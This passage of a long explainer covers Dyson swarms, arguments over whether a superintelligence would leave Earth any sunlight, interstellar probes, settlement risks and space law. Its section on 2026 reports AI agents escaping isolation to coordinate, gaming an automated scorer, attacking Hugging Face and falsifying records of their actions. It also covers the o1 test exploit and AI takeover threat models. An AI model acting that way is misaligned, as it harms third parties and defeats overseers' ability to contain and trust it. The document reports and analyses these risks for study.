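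The model also implies that abundant resources elsewhere wouldn't protect Earth, because the agent will take Earth's resources too unless collecting them would use more resources than it gained. This contradicts the physicist Frank Tipler's claim that powerful machines would leave people alone because resources are so abundant. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules in living matter. By those figures, burning the whole biosphere would yield only as much energy as ten days of sunlight, so the agent could gain far more energy by taking the light.

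All this follows from the strong assumptions that the agent can work out the best possible plan, that extra resources never harm it, and that it stands outside the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that no real system could calculate so perfectly, and that their model does not show when a more limited one would start to behave this way. They think a sufficiently powerful system that came close to maximising a score would probably do the same if it could find out how.

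### Limited goals and doubtful theorems

Giving an AI a small goal might not avoid the problem. Bostrom considers an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again to be sure, then build more equipment to check the count, and continue forever, because each check makes success very slightly more likely.

The example works only if checking takes nothing away from the AI's goal, as Bostrom notes in a footnote. Suppose the AI starts with one chance in a thousand that it has made a mistake, and each check halves that chance. If each check also reduced the goal's value by a trillionth, the AI would stop after about thirty checks. The hard part is building a system that reliably counts such losses, including those from actions its designers did not foresee.

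Another proposal, which goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, is an AI that accepts any plan above a certain standard instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares object that building a second, more ambitious AI might also meet the standard. The design therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but their objection doesn't show that the AI would choose that plan over a modest one that met the standard equally well.

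Several philosophers have questioned the step from theorems to real machines. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, criticises a group of results including Benson-Tilsen and Soares's. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs to explain what it means to "promote" a goal. This matters in the 32-paperclip case, where a billionth check raises the chance of success so little that it is unclear whether it gives the AI a reason to act.

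In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires, but concludes that we should not think it more likely than not to gather resources. One reader objected that his models leave out the kind of action in dispute, collecting something now to have better options later. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that they would, but says it may be of limited use for prediction.

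These criticisms make it hard to predict what an arbitrary AI would do. They are less reassuring about an AI that has an open-ended goal and already controls self-replicating machines, because more energy would clearly help that AI and would be easy to get.

### Asking for $77 from a man with $170 billion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the best-known argument that a superintelligence would take Earth's sunlight in 2024. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* responds to the claim that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth's share.

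A full Dyson swarm could keep Earth lit by leaving a gap, forgoing 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault would hardly notice the loss, but he does not send $77 to everyone who might like it. Even if he gave money away at random, he would run out after about two billion gifts, and there are far more possible things to spend $77 on, so he would have to want that particular thing. Similarly, an AI that leaves a gap has slightly less energy for everything else it values, so it will leave one only if it values something on Earth that needs the light.

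Yudkowsky's argument is narrower than many of its critics assume. He argues that the size of the solar system would not save people from an AI that was indifferent to them, and does not claim here to prove that an AI would be indifferent. One reader agreed with that conditional claim in the comments on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, another posting of the essay. Yudkowsky also points out that an AI that did care about people wouldn't need a large solar system. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

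Yudkowsky then asks why an AI would take all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. His simplest answer is commercial. If an AI company built a system that escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that can cure cancer, and he thinks training a system to solve harder problems also makes it more persistent. He adds that if an AI had many goals, and even one of them could always use more energy, it would have a reason to enclose the Sun.

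This reasoning explains why companies would build persistent machines, but persistence at a task is not the same as a goal with no upper limit. A system could try extremely hard to cure a disease and then have no use for a second star's worth of power. Yudkowsky replies that such limits make a goal more complicated, so training is less likely to produce them by chance, and that even a lazy AI might build an energetic successor to do its work. Nobody has tested either claim on a system anywhere near that capable.

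### What the gap would really cost

The $77 is a minimum because sunlight reaches Earth from the Sun's whole disc, not a single point. For people on Earth to see the whole disc, collectors at Mercury's distance would have to leave a clear circle about 860,000 kilometres across. About 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output would pass through it, about 30,000 times what reaches Earth, which would raise Arnault's $77 to about $2.3 million. An AI could capture most of the extra light by placing more collectors farther out, around the edges of the beam. Alternatively, it could close the gap and light Earth with lamps or mirrors.

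An AI that wanted computing power might prefer to take the Sun apart and save its fuel rather than let it shine. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the physical limits on a computer's speed and memory rise with its energy, most of which is in its mass. The AI could still use lamps to give Earth its present sunlight for five billion years. This would take hydrogen equal to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's mass, assuming the AI had reactors that could fuse it.

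Sparing Earth's surface might also slow the AI down, since an AI in a hurry could build its first factories and launch sites there without worrying about pollution or heat. One participant in an online discussion guessed that the delay would be about a month, because the AI could build the swarm from the Moon, Mercury and asteroids instead. A month is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the time the Sun has left, so the delay would hardly matter to an AI that had no rivals and didn't mind waiting. But if the AI were racing a rival with an equal swarm, and both swarms doubled every month, a month's delay would cut its share of the Sun from a half to a third.

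### Whether people could pay for the light

Some writers expect AI systems to trade with people instead of taking what they have. These writers often cite comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

Yudkowsky gives an example of two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. The first needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. The second needs 10 hours to make either 10 hot dogs or 15 buns. Without trade, the first works 26 hours and the second works 50. If the first makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, it works 25 hours and the second works 45.

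Both countries gain from the trade, but the more productive one saves only one hour. If it could save two hours by seizing the other's land, it would do better to end the trade. The rule compares trading with not trading, and assumes that both sides keep their land and survive. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which could still do useful work after cars arrived, but often not enough to pay for their hay. To buy their sunlight, people would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than what the AI could make with the same light. A superintelligence with better machines would probably get more from the light than people could.

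Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach a similar conclusion. In their model, an agent trades only while it gains more from trade than it would from force. It is reasonable to expect trade to be the better option until the agent becomes much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

People would therefore have the most to offer early, while an AI still needed their chip factories and rockets. But people would also need to make it keep the bargain later, when it no longer needed them. Bostrom describes one way this might work, in which an agent that wants others to trust it adopts keeping its promises as a final goal and lets them inspect the change. This works only if people can tell a real change from a faked one.

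Several AI systems might share the Sun, in which case people would need only one of them on their side. An AI that owned a millionth of the swarm could pay for all of Earth's light with about 1/2,200 of its income, if the others were willing to sell it.

### A very small amount of kindness

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that power over people would be dangerous but doubts that an AI would care about them so little. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* reprints his exchange with Nate Soares, Benson-Tilsen's co-author. Christiano measures kindness as the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as giving a 90% chance that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He asks why they are so confident that it would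 be a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

| Use or share | Power (watts) | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Running eight billion human bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| World energy supply in 2025 | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| A trillionth of the Sun | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁻¹² |
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A millionth of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 10⁻⁶ |
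| Light through a simple gap at Mercury's distance | 5 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

A millionth of the Sun's output is more than 2,000 times the sunlight Earth receives, but leaving a simple gap in an inner swarm would mean giving up more than a millionth. A trillionth would provide only about 0.2% of Earth's present sunlight. That would be too little for forests and oceans, but it is twenty times the world's energy supply and could light enough indoor farms to feed everyone. An AI that was only slightly kind could therefore keep people alive without preserving the Earth as it is.

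Christiano gives two main reasons to expect some kindness from an AI. The first is that human preferences are a mix from many sources, and the more separate preferences an AI has, the more likely it is that at least a few favour weaker beings. The second is that developers train AI systems to imitate people and to treat them well. He concedes that kindness would eventually disappear if training continued long enough on cases where it was a serious handicap.

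Soares agrees that a trillionth, spent in exactly the right way, would give people a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubts that an AI would spend it that way. It might grant people's wishes literally and let them ruin themselves, or satisfy preferences that they would have outgrown. Soares also questions whether people are kind in Christiano's sense. He says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 on turning them into creatures that understood friendship. An AI might similarly prefer to replace people with something it liked better. One reply in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, the Soares post that started the exchange, is that helping someone without killing them doesn't require a rare kind of caring, since most people would ask the beneficiaries, find that they did not want to die, and leave them alive.

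The rejoinder is persuasive about an AI that cares about what people themselves want, but Soares worries that training could produce many other kinds of caring. Neither side has much evidence, because Christiano is reasoning from one species and Soares from a guess about how many kinds of caring are possible.

Kindness on this scale would not make a takeover safe. Christiano himself puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, partly because of fighting and rapid industrialisation. Bostrom notes that people might also threaten an AI, for example by building a rival superintelligence, and preventing that might be worth far more to the AI than Earth's sunlight.

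### Whether anyone would build such an AI

Yudkowsky and Soares made the broader case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence goals that include human survival, so one built with anything like present methods would use Earth's matter and energy for its own purposes, and people would die. They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. They do not object to using the stars. In a footnote quoted in *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a Mindplex review that favours building superintelligence, they hope that life from Earth, including superhuman AI, will one day fill the stars "with fun and wonder".

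The review assumes that somebody will build a superintelligence and expects the result to be good. Other sceptics reject the first claim. If nobody ever builds one, the question of whether it would leave Earth any light does not arise. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey was not certain that even artificial general intelligence would arrive this century. People might still build a Dyson swarm with less capable robots, and its owners would then have a better chance of staying in control.

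### What AI agents did in 2026

Yudkowsky's evidence from 2024 was a hacking exercise that OpenAI gave its o1 model. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a fault in the test system and used it to start a new copy of the program and make that copy output the answer.

A much larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scorer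 worked. Agents took part even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some also falsified parts of the record of their actions.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to let AI run machinery far from Earth. Some details may be wrong, because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

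The incident is evidence about whether AI agents obey instructions. It also fits Omohundro's argument on a small scale, since agents with a narrow goal broke into other people's computers when doing so looked useful. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which suggests that separate copies of an AI might cooperate against their owner's instructions. But the agents Wijk and colleagues describe had the goal of passing a test, and an agent that has passed has no use for more energy. To take the Sun, an AI would need a goal that more energy could always serve, and it would have to pursue that goal for years after its original task was over.

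An agent that breaks rules to pass a test might have other goals that it had no chance to pursue during the test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators of such incidents to examine whether an agent would have done something worse in different circumstances.

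## Sending probes to other stars and galaxies

Anyone who wanted more energy than the Sun could provide would have to go to other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg designed their Mercury swarm to power that expansion. They calculate that a few hours of its output could send self-replicating probes towards every galaxy within reach. Some probes would travel for billions of years, so whoever launched them would have to decide the probes' purpose before launch.

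### A payload of thirty grams

Each probe consists of a replicator, which copies itself at the destination, and a rocket that slows it down on arrival. In 1980 Robert Freitas, who also worked on NASA's lunar factory, designed a starship with a 500-ton replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg treat that as an upper limit and think 30 grams might be enough. An acorn weighs about a gram and can build an oak tree that makes more acorns. The replicator's plans and AI software would add only a few grams if they were stored as densely as information in DNA. But the replicator would have to start on an asteroid, without the soil, water and air that an acorn uses.

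A launcher in the solar system would provide the speed, so the probe would carry fuel only for stopping. The ratio of its starting mass m₀ to its final mass m₁ is m₀/m₁ = exp[(c/u) artanh(v/c)], where v is the cruising speed, u the exhaust speed and c the speed of light. For a fusion rocket, Armstrong and Sandberg put u at 8.4% of c. Stopping a 30-gram probe from 80% of c would take a rocket with a starting mass of about 14 tonnes. Stopping it from 99% of c would take more than a billion tonnes, so they assume an antimatter rocket for that speed.

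They also assume that the rocket uses its own structure as propellant. The engine would have to keep working while the vehicle shrank from 15 tonnes to 30 grams, and nobody knows how to build a fusion engine like that. A magnetic sail that brakes against the target galaxy's magnetic field might avoid the problem. The expansion of the universe also slows a probe relative to the galaxies around it, so the most distant targets need the least braking.

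### Dust

If a probe were travelling at 99% of the speed of light, a dust grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram would hit it with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes that must leave for one to arrive is R = e^(dAρ), where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a cross-section of one square centimetre and get about 31 for the farthest galaxies, which they round up to 40. At lower speeds, two probes per galaxy are enough.

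The cross-section is very optimistic for the heavier probes. A 15-tonne probe with that cross-section and the density of water would be a rod 150 kilometres long. If it were a ball, its cross-section would be more than 70,000 times as large, and almost no unshielded probes would arrive. The paper mentions possible shields, such as a lightweight screen flying ahead of the probe, but leaves them out of the calculation.

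Dust is also much thicker inside galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that launching probes directly from the Sun to other galaxies may be impossible, and suggest staging posts several thousand light-years outside the Milky Way. Probes would take thousands of years to reach the posts, which is a short delay on this scale, but nobody in the solar system could supervise the main launch from there.

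### Six hours of sunlight

The table gives the paper's four versions, all with 30-gram replicators. The last column assumes that a complete swarm does nothing else.

| Braking | Speed (share of c) | Launch mass | Galaxies in range | Probes per galaxy | Time to power the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
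| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Expansion of the universe | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

The six hours in the paper's title are the time needed to power the launch in the fusion case. This accounts for the swarm's one-third efficiency and for launchers that waste half the power they receive. The time depends mostly on the replicator's mass. With 500-ton replicators, it would be between 754 and 11,400 years.

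To bring a probe to 80% of the speed of light at 10,000 g, an electromagnetic launcher would need a track 600 million kilometres long, four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Lasers or particle beams might push the probes without a track. Sending 1.5 billion fusion probes in six hours would require 70,000 launches a second. The owner could instead spread the launches over a year and use less than 0.1% of the swarm's power.

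Armstrong and Sandberg's paper is mainly about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. If launches are this easy, other civilisations could have made them too. Probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than 2.5 million galaxies. The absence of such probes may mean that nobody else existed to send them, but it is also some evidence that the journey is harder than Armstrong and Sandberg calculated.

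### Galaxies that slip out of reach

Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, nothing that leaves now can ever reach the most distant galaxies. Even a light signal can reach only galaxies whose current distance is less than D = ∫ c dt/a(t), integrated from the signal's departure into the infinite future, where a(t) is the size of the universe relative to today. *A Map of the Universe* places this limit at a redshift of 1.69, where light from galaxies reaches us stretched to 2.69 times its original wavelength. Its figures imply a current distance of about 15 billion light-years. The region inside that limit, called the reachable universe, contains roughly six billion bright galaxies and 2 × 10²¹ stars, about 3% of the stars in the observable universe.

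If probes launch a year later, they lose the first year of travel, so the farthest distance they can reach shrinks by one light-year. That puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, or roughly one bright galaxy, out of reach.

Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* considers what such delays mean for someone who wants the future to contain as many good lives as possible. The loss is enormous in absolute terms, especially since stars also burn unused in the meantime. But Bostrom argues that this person should put safety before speed, because a catastrophe could mean losing everything. At the rate above, waiting 50 million years would put about 1% of the galaxies out of reach. Counting only that loss, the wait would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of losing everything by more than one percentage point. Competition weakens the argument, because an owner who waits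 could lose far more galaxies to a rival who doesn't.

### Orders that arrive too late

An order from Earth takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. The sender then waits just as long to learn whether anyone obeyed. If a probe left at 99% of the speed of light and its owner sent a recall order a year later, the order would take 99 years to catch up. The probe would then have enough fuel to stop, but not to come back.

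The expansion of the universe eventually makes even a slow conversation with distant settlers impossible, a problem that *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) addresses. Earth could hear only from settlers within half the maximum distance that a probe flying at almost the speed of light could reach, because the message home has to cover the same distance as the probe. That region contains an eighth of the reachable galaxies. If Earth waited for news of the settlers' arrival before sending instructions, the instructions could reach only those within a third of the maximum distance, or one reachable galaxy in 27.

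Controlling who launches would also be difficult. Launching one fusion probe would take three years of the world's current energy production, but someone who owned a millionth of a full swarm could launch one every 14 seconds. Armstrong and Sandberg expect some groups to leave to escape a dominant power. That power might respond by sending "police probes" to most of the universe first, even if it had no other use for the galaxies.

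### Faithful copies or independent powers

A maker who cannot send useful orders to its probes has to build its goals into them. If every copy keeps those goals, including any mistakes in them, the maker's choices could determine what happens in distant galaxies long after the maker is gone. This would be an extreme case of lock-in, in which control or values become so entrenched that they last indefinitely.

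Armstrong and Sandberg think central control is plausible because their probes fly straight to their targets. A probe that reached a galaxy would build a swarm there and launch probes to every star in that galaxy, so there could be as few as two launches between home and the farthest settlement. That leaves little opportunity for goals to change from one generation of settlements to the next.

But counting launches leaves out most of the copying. Each new swarm would have to go through about 80 doublings to grow from a 30-gram replicator to half the mass of Mercury. Machines can compare digital copies and correct errors, so the instructions might survive intact. It is less certain that AI systems would keep interpreting them the same way after learning from different surroundings for millions of years. If they didn't, the settlements would become independent powers with a common origin.

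### Spending everything on speed

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, examines what independent settlers would do if they landed at a star, built up resources and sent out "seeds" to settle more stars. If the stops are ten light-years apart and the seeds fly at 80% of the speed of light, settlers who spend 50 years at each stop take 6,250 years to advance 1,000 light-years, while those who spend five years take 1,750. The slower settlers therefore arrive at stars that faster ones have already claimed.

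Hanson states this as a limit on how fast the frontier can move. The frontier moves at the highest speed x/T that keeps G at 1 or more, where x is the distance between stops, T is the time from one settlement to the next, and G is the number of seeds a settlement launches divided by the number needed for one to survive. If settlers at the front had more than one surviving seed each, some could give up the surplus to go faster, and their descendants would take over the front. Eventually, each settlement's entire effort produces an average of one surviving seed.

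Settlers at the frontier would therefore leave early and devote much of their resources to speed and protection against collisions, whatever else they might have valued. Doubling a seed's resistance to collisions could raise its chance of survival from one in a trillion to one in a million. Few settlers would stay far behind the frontier, so large amounts of matter and energy there could go unused.

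This result requires that settlers have varied goals and enough independence to act on them, and that the expansion last long enough for the fastest to win. It also assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in empty star systems. If an owner could keep a star without getting there first, settlers would have much less reason to race. Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce such rights against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. An agreement to divide the galaxies would face the same difficulty unless the probes carried the means to enforce it.

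Armstrong and Sandberg reply that competition needs many generations to select the fastest settlers, and direct flights allow only a few. Which account is right could depend on how dangerous dust makes long flights. Settlers have little reason to stop on the way if a few dozen probes are enough to reach any galaxy, but if long flights are too dangerous, they have to advance in short hops, which allows the many generations Hanson's process needs.

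Speed would still matter on direct flights. A probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light could leave 590,000 years after one travelling at 80% and reach Andromeda first. A lead of months or years, which could decide a race for the Sun, would hardly matter over this distance unless the leader stopped others from launching.

Hanson does not think the outcome is inevitable. In his 2008 paper on the space frontier, he says it depends on how well people coordinate during a crucial period. His *Biting Evolution Bullets* explains that this period begins when competitive interstellar settlement becomes possible. While the home system is still growing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced expeditions after anyone who breaks the rules. It loses that ability once its growth slows and enough varied settlers are moving away fast. A strong central government might prevent the race, but it could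 become totalitarian, and Hanson is "far from sure" that the risk is worth taking.

### Whether settlement endangers everyone

Jordan Stone, who proposed the three stages of competition, has argued that spreading to other stars could be fatal. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) concerns disasters that start in one place and spread through a galaxy. They include hostile self-replicating machines, a malicious superintelligence, and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter it reached. If each independent star system has some chance of starting such a disaster, one becomes nearly certain given enough systems and enough time. Stone later said that "probably" in the title meant just over 50%.

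Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, replied in the comments with a simple model in which each settled planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle the lost planets unless all are lost in the same century.

| Settled planets | Chance per century of losing everything |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
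| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |

Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. A few extra settlements provide backups, but adding a great many creates more chances for a disaster that would destroy the backups too. With 100 billion systems, keeping the total risk to 1% per century would require each system's chance of causing such a disaster to be less than one in ten trillion per century.

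Other commenters objected that different civilisations' chances of causing a catastrophe are not independent. If physics forbids vacuum decay, no number of reckless civilisations will cause it. Stone puts the chance that vacuum decay is possible at 50% and assumes that advanced technology could trigger anything physics allows. Lukas Finnveden disputed that assumption, noting that physics can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms, far too little to make one. Stone's argument is therefore strong only if physics allows at least one unstoppable weapon and someone can build it.

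### Attack and defence between stars

Stone and Finnveden disagree about whether distance protects a target from less exotic weapons. Stone assumes that attackers with enough resources eventually defeat any defence, for example with self-replicating machines that study it and redesign themselves. Finnveden expects advanced settlements to detect and destroy such machines before they become too powerful. He also argues that a distant attacker has to concentrate energy on a small target, which can escape by moving unpredictably.

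An attacker at the nearest star would see its target as it was more than four years earlier, and a laser beam would take another four years to arrive. A habitat that changed its speed by one metre a second could by then be 270,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected it. But an attacker with 1% of the Sun's output could light up the whole area where the habitat might be, about 12,000 times as brightly as sunlight at Earth. The habitat would have to change its speed by about 100 metres a second to force the attacker to spread the beam until it was roughly as bright as ordinary sunlight. It could probably do so with years to prepare, and greater distances would make escape easier.

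A planet cannot move out of the way of an attack from another star. *Space settlement and the time of perils* raises the question of whether interstellar death rays are feasible. Optics does not rule them out, since a perfect mirror ten kilometres across could focus infrared laser light from the nearest star onto an area smaller than the Earth. The target would get no warning, because the beam would arrive at the same time as the first light from the weapon. If somebody saw the launch, a projectile from the same star would give about a year's warning at 80% of the speed of light and about 16 days at 99%.

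Capturing a settlement would be harder than destroying it. Small replicators would first have to slow down, giving off radiation that defenders might detect, and then face an owner who already had a swarm. In Hanson's model, the first seed to land keeps the star, which assumes that such owners always win. *Space settlement and the time of perils* suggests that settlements with little contact would also have little to fight about, much as Bolivia and Bhutan do not go to war.

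Stone wants a ban on interstellar travel until a governing system can accompany the settlers and detect and block every route to a galactic disaster. Such a system would have to be almost all-knowing and impossible to overthrow, so he thinks it may require a superintelligence. One commenter expected a simpler system to be enough, in which AI monitors travel with settlers and enforce the law. Avi Parrack wrote that he had long opposed strong government in space for fear of tyranny, but now thinks it might be necessary even if defenders have the advantage. Defences that protect a peaceful settlement would also prevent outsiders from stopping one that tortured its inhabitants.

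## The Outer Space Treaty applied to planets and sunlight

The governing system Stone wants does not exist, but space already has some law, most of it based on the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. More than 110 countries have ratified the treaty, including all the major spacefaring ones (IBTimes Australia, *Who Owns the Moon?*). Its main aim, according to Rowan (2025) in *The Geopolitical Economy of Space Resources*, was to keep the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting in or over space. The drafters were not thinking about mining companies or Dyson swarms, so applying the treaty to them means interpreting very general language.

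Article I of the Outer Space Treaty lets every state explore and use space freely, with access to every area of every celestial body. States must do so "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", but the article doesn't define how to measure that benefit or give anyone a right to a share of it.

Article II, the non-appropriation rule, bars "national appropriation" of outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Article VI makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space as well as its own missions. The state must authorise and keep supervising those companies' activities, which the United States does for SpaceX partly through the Starmind licence.

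Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it, and the object's owner still owns it wherever it goes. Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" for each other's interests. A state that expects its plans to interfere harmfully with another's peaceful use of space must consult first, but does not need the other state's consent.

### Who owns mined material

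The treaty has no article on mining. Those who argue that miners should own what they extract start from the freedom to use space in Article I, and often compare mining to fishing. No country owns the high seas, but a crew owns the fish it catches. Supporters say mining companies similarly want the material and have no interest in ruling the place it came from.

Four countries have written this view into national law: the United States in 2015, Luxembourg in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. The American law entitles citizens and companies to own and sell what they extract, and disclaims any American sovereignty over celestial bodies.

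Rowan rejects the distinction between property and territory. Investors will not pay for a mine in space unless a government promises to uphold the company's title, so the private claim depends on state power. Rowan concludes that this claim amounts to a territorial claim "by other means". The Stimson Center, an American think tank, also finds the national laws hard to reconcile with the treaty.

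Rowan's argument is stronger as politics than as a reading of the treaty, since a government can uphold a crew's title to the fish it catches without owning the sea. But the fishing comparison is also weak, because fish move around and breed, while a mine occupies one site and uses it up.

A company would also struggle to argue that Article II bars only *national* appropriation, not private, because Article VI requires governments to ensure that their companies follow the treaty. A government can hardly license a company to take what the government itself may not.

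The 1979 Moon Agreement instead declared the resources of the Moon and the solar system's other celestial bodies the "common heritage of mankind". According to Gustavfson (2024), members had to accept an international authority over mining and share the benefits, with special consideration for developing countries. Fewer than twenty countries have joined, none of them major space powers. Gustavfson suggests that those powers did not want to share what had taken them decades of research and investment to reach. The members planned to work out the details once mining was about to become feasible, so they have never settled how large anyone's share would be.

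### The Artemis Accords and the UN talks

The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries launched in 2020, take the American side by affirming that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. They also allow "safety zones" around a mission, which other countries should not enter without coordinating first. NASA (2026) announced Uzbekistan as the 77th country to sign, and Vietnam became the 78th shortly afterward, in October 2026, according to MeteoWeb's *Spazio* (2026).

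The Accords are non-binding and do not amend the treaty (Space Daily, *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967*, 2026), but they could still affect its meaning. Lawyers who interpret a treaty may consider how its parties have applied it, if this practice shows that the parties agree. The Accords' 78 signatures are useful evidence of agreement, but China and Russia have not signed.

China and Russia lead a rival project, the International Lunar Research Station, and some states belong to both it and the Accords. In October 2026 Matt Anderson, NASA's deputy administrator, said that the two countries could join the Accords if they came to share the principles, but that he did not think they did (TV Shenja, *NASA*). Russia has criticised the national mining laws. China wants to extract lunar resources itself, so it may object less to mining than to the United States writing the rules.

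In Global Times' *ITU adopts first-ever resolution on spectrum use for lunar exploration* (2026), a Chinese expert made a similar argument about radio frequencies. He called deep-space frequencies a shared resource, opposed any country taking them unilaterally, and wanted all countries to draft the rules together. He did not extend the argument to minerals.

The United Nations has a working group on space resources, open to all members of its Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. The group is due to write a set of recommended principles by 2027, which the committee must approve by consensus before the General Assembly can adopt them. The UN's space office (UNOOSA) gives the timetable on its page *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*.

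In late 2025, the group was still divided on the main question, whether extracting resources counts as national appropriation. Its October draft included a sentence stating that extraction is not inherently national appropriation, but only as a possible addition. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists that sentence among proposals that had not reached a "common understanding". A passage in UNOOSA's draft preamble, also still in brackets, would state that the principles create no binding rights or obligations.

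In April 2026 the group was going through the text line by line. In a report transcribed in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, the chair promised a consolidated draft by early September and up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September, before the next session.

| Instrument | Binding? | Position on mined material | Main weakness |
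|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Yes, for its members | Members share the benefits | No major space power joined |
| National laws, 2015 to 2021 | Yes, within each country | The miner owns it | Other countries need not accept the title |
| Artemis Accords, 2020 | No | Extraction is not inherently appropriation | China and Russia have not signed |
| UN principles, due 2027 | Probably not | Undecided | Any member can block consensus |

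### Whether using up a planet means taking it

If mining is lawful, a company may presumably take as much of Mercury as it likes, because the treaty sets no limit on the total. The Mercury plan would continue until the whole planet was gone.

On one reading of Article II, a builder that uses up all of Mercury has appropriated it, because the article lists "use" among the ways of appropriating a celestial body and the builder leaves none for anyone else. Other countries also could not exercise their right of access under Article I to a planet that no longer existed. On the opposing reading, appropriating something means asserting a right to exclude others, so a builder that claimed no territory and let rivals dig alongside would have appropriated nothing, however much rock it removed.

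The second reading is hard to defend for a whole planet, because rivals would have little room to dig alongside. The Mercury plan's launchers would crowd the whole surface, so a safety zone around them would cover the planet. The Accords treat such zones as temporary, ending when the operation does, but this operation would not end until Mercury had been completely dismantled.

The first reading is hard to apply to small bodies. A rocky asteroid ten metres across has a mass of about 1,300 tonnes, and a company that mined it might well use all of it. Few governments would call that appropriation. The treaty does not define "celestial body", so it does not distinguish a movable rock from a planet. If using up the rock is lawful and using up Mercury is not, the limit lies somewhere between 10⁶ and 3 × 10²³ kilograms, but no court or treaty has set it.

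Engineers could avoid most of the problem by making the collectors thinner. A swarm of bare film would use only about the top kilometre of Mercury's rock, and other countries could still land there afterwards. A working swarm would use more rock, but the owner of a light swarm could argue much more convincingly that it had only mined Mercury.

Turning Mercury into solar collectors would also replace land that no one can own with equipment that belongs to someone. Under Article VIII, other states have to respect the ownership of a machine, including one that its owner built on a celestial body. The article does not settle who first owns a machine made from unowned rock. It also leaves out machines built in orbiting factories, where Armstrong and Sandberg propose doing some of the manufacturing.

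### How much sunlight a swarm may collect

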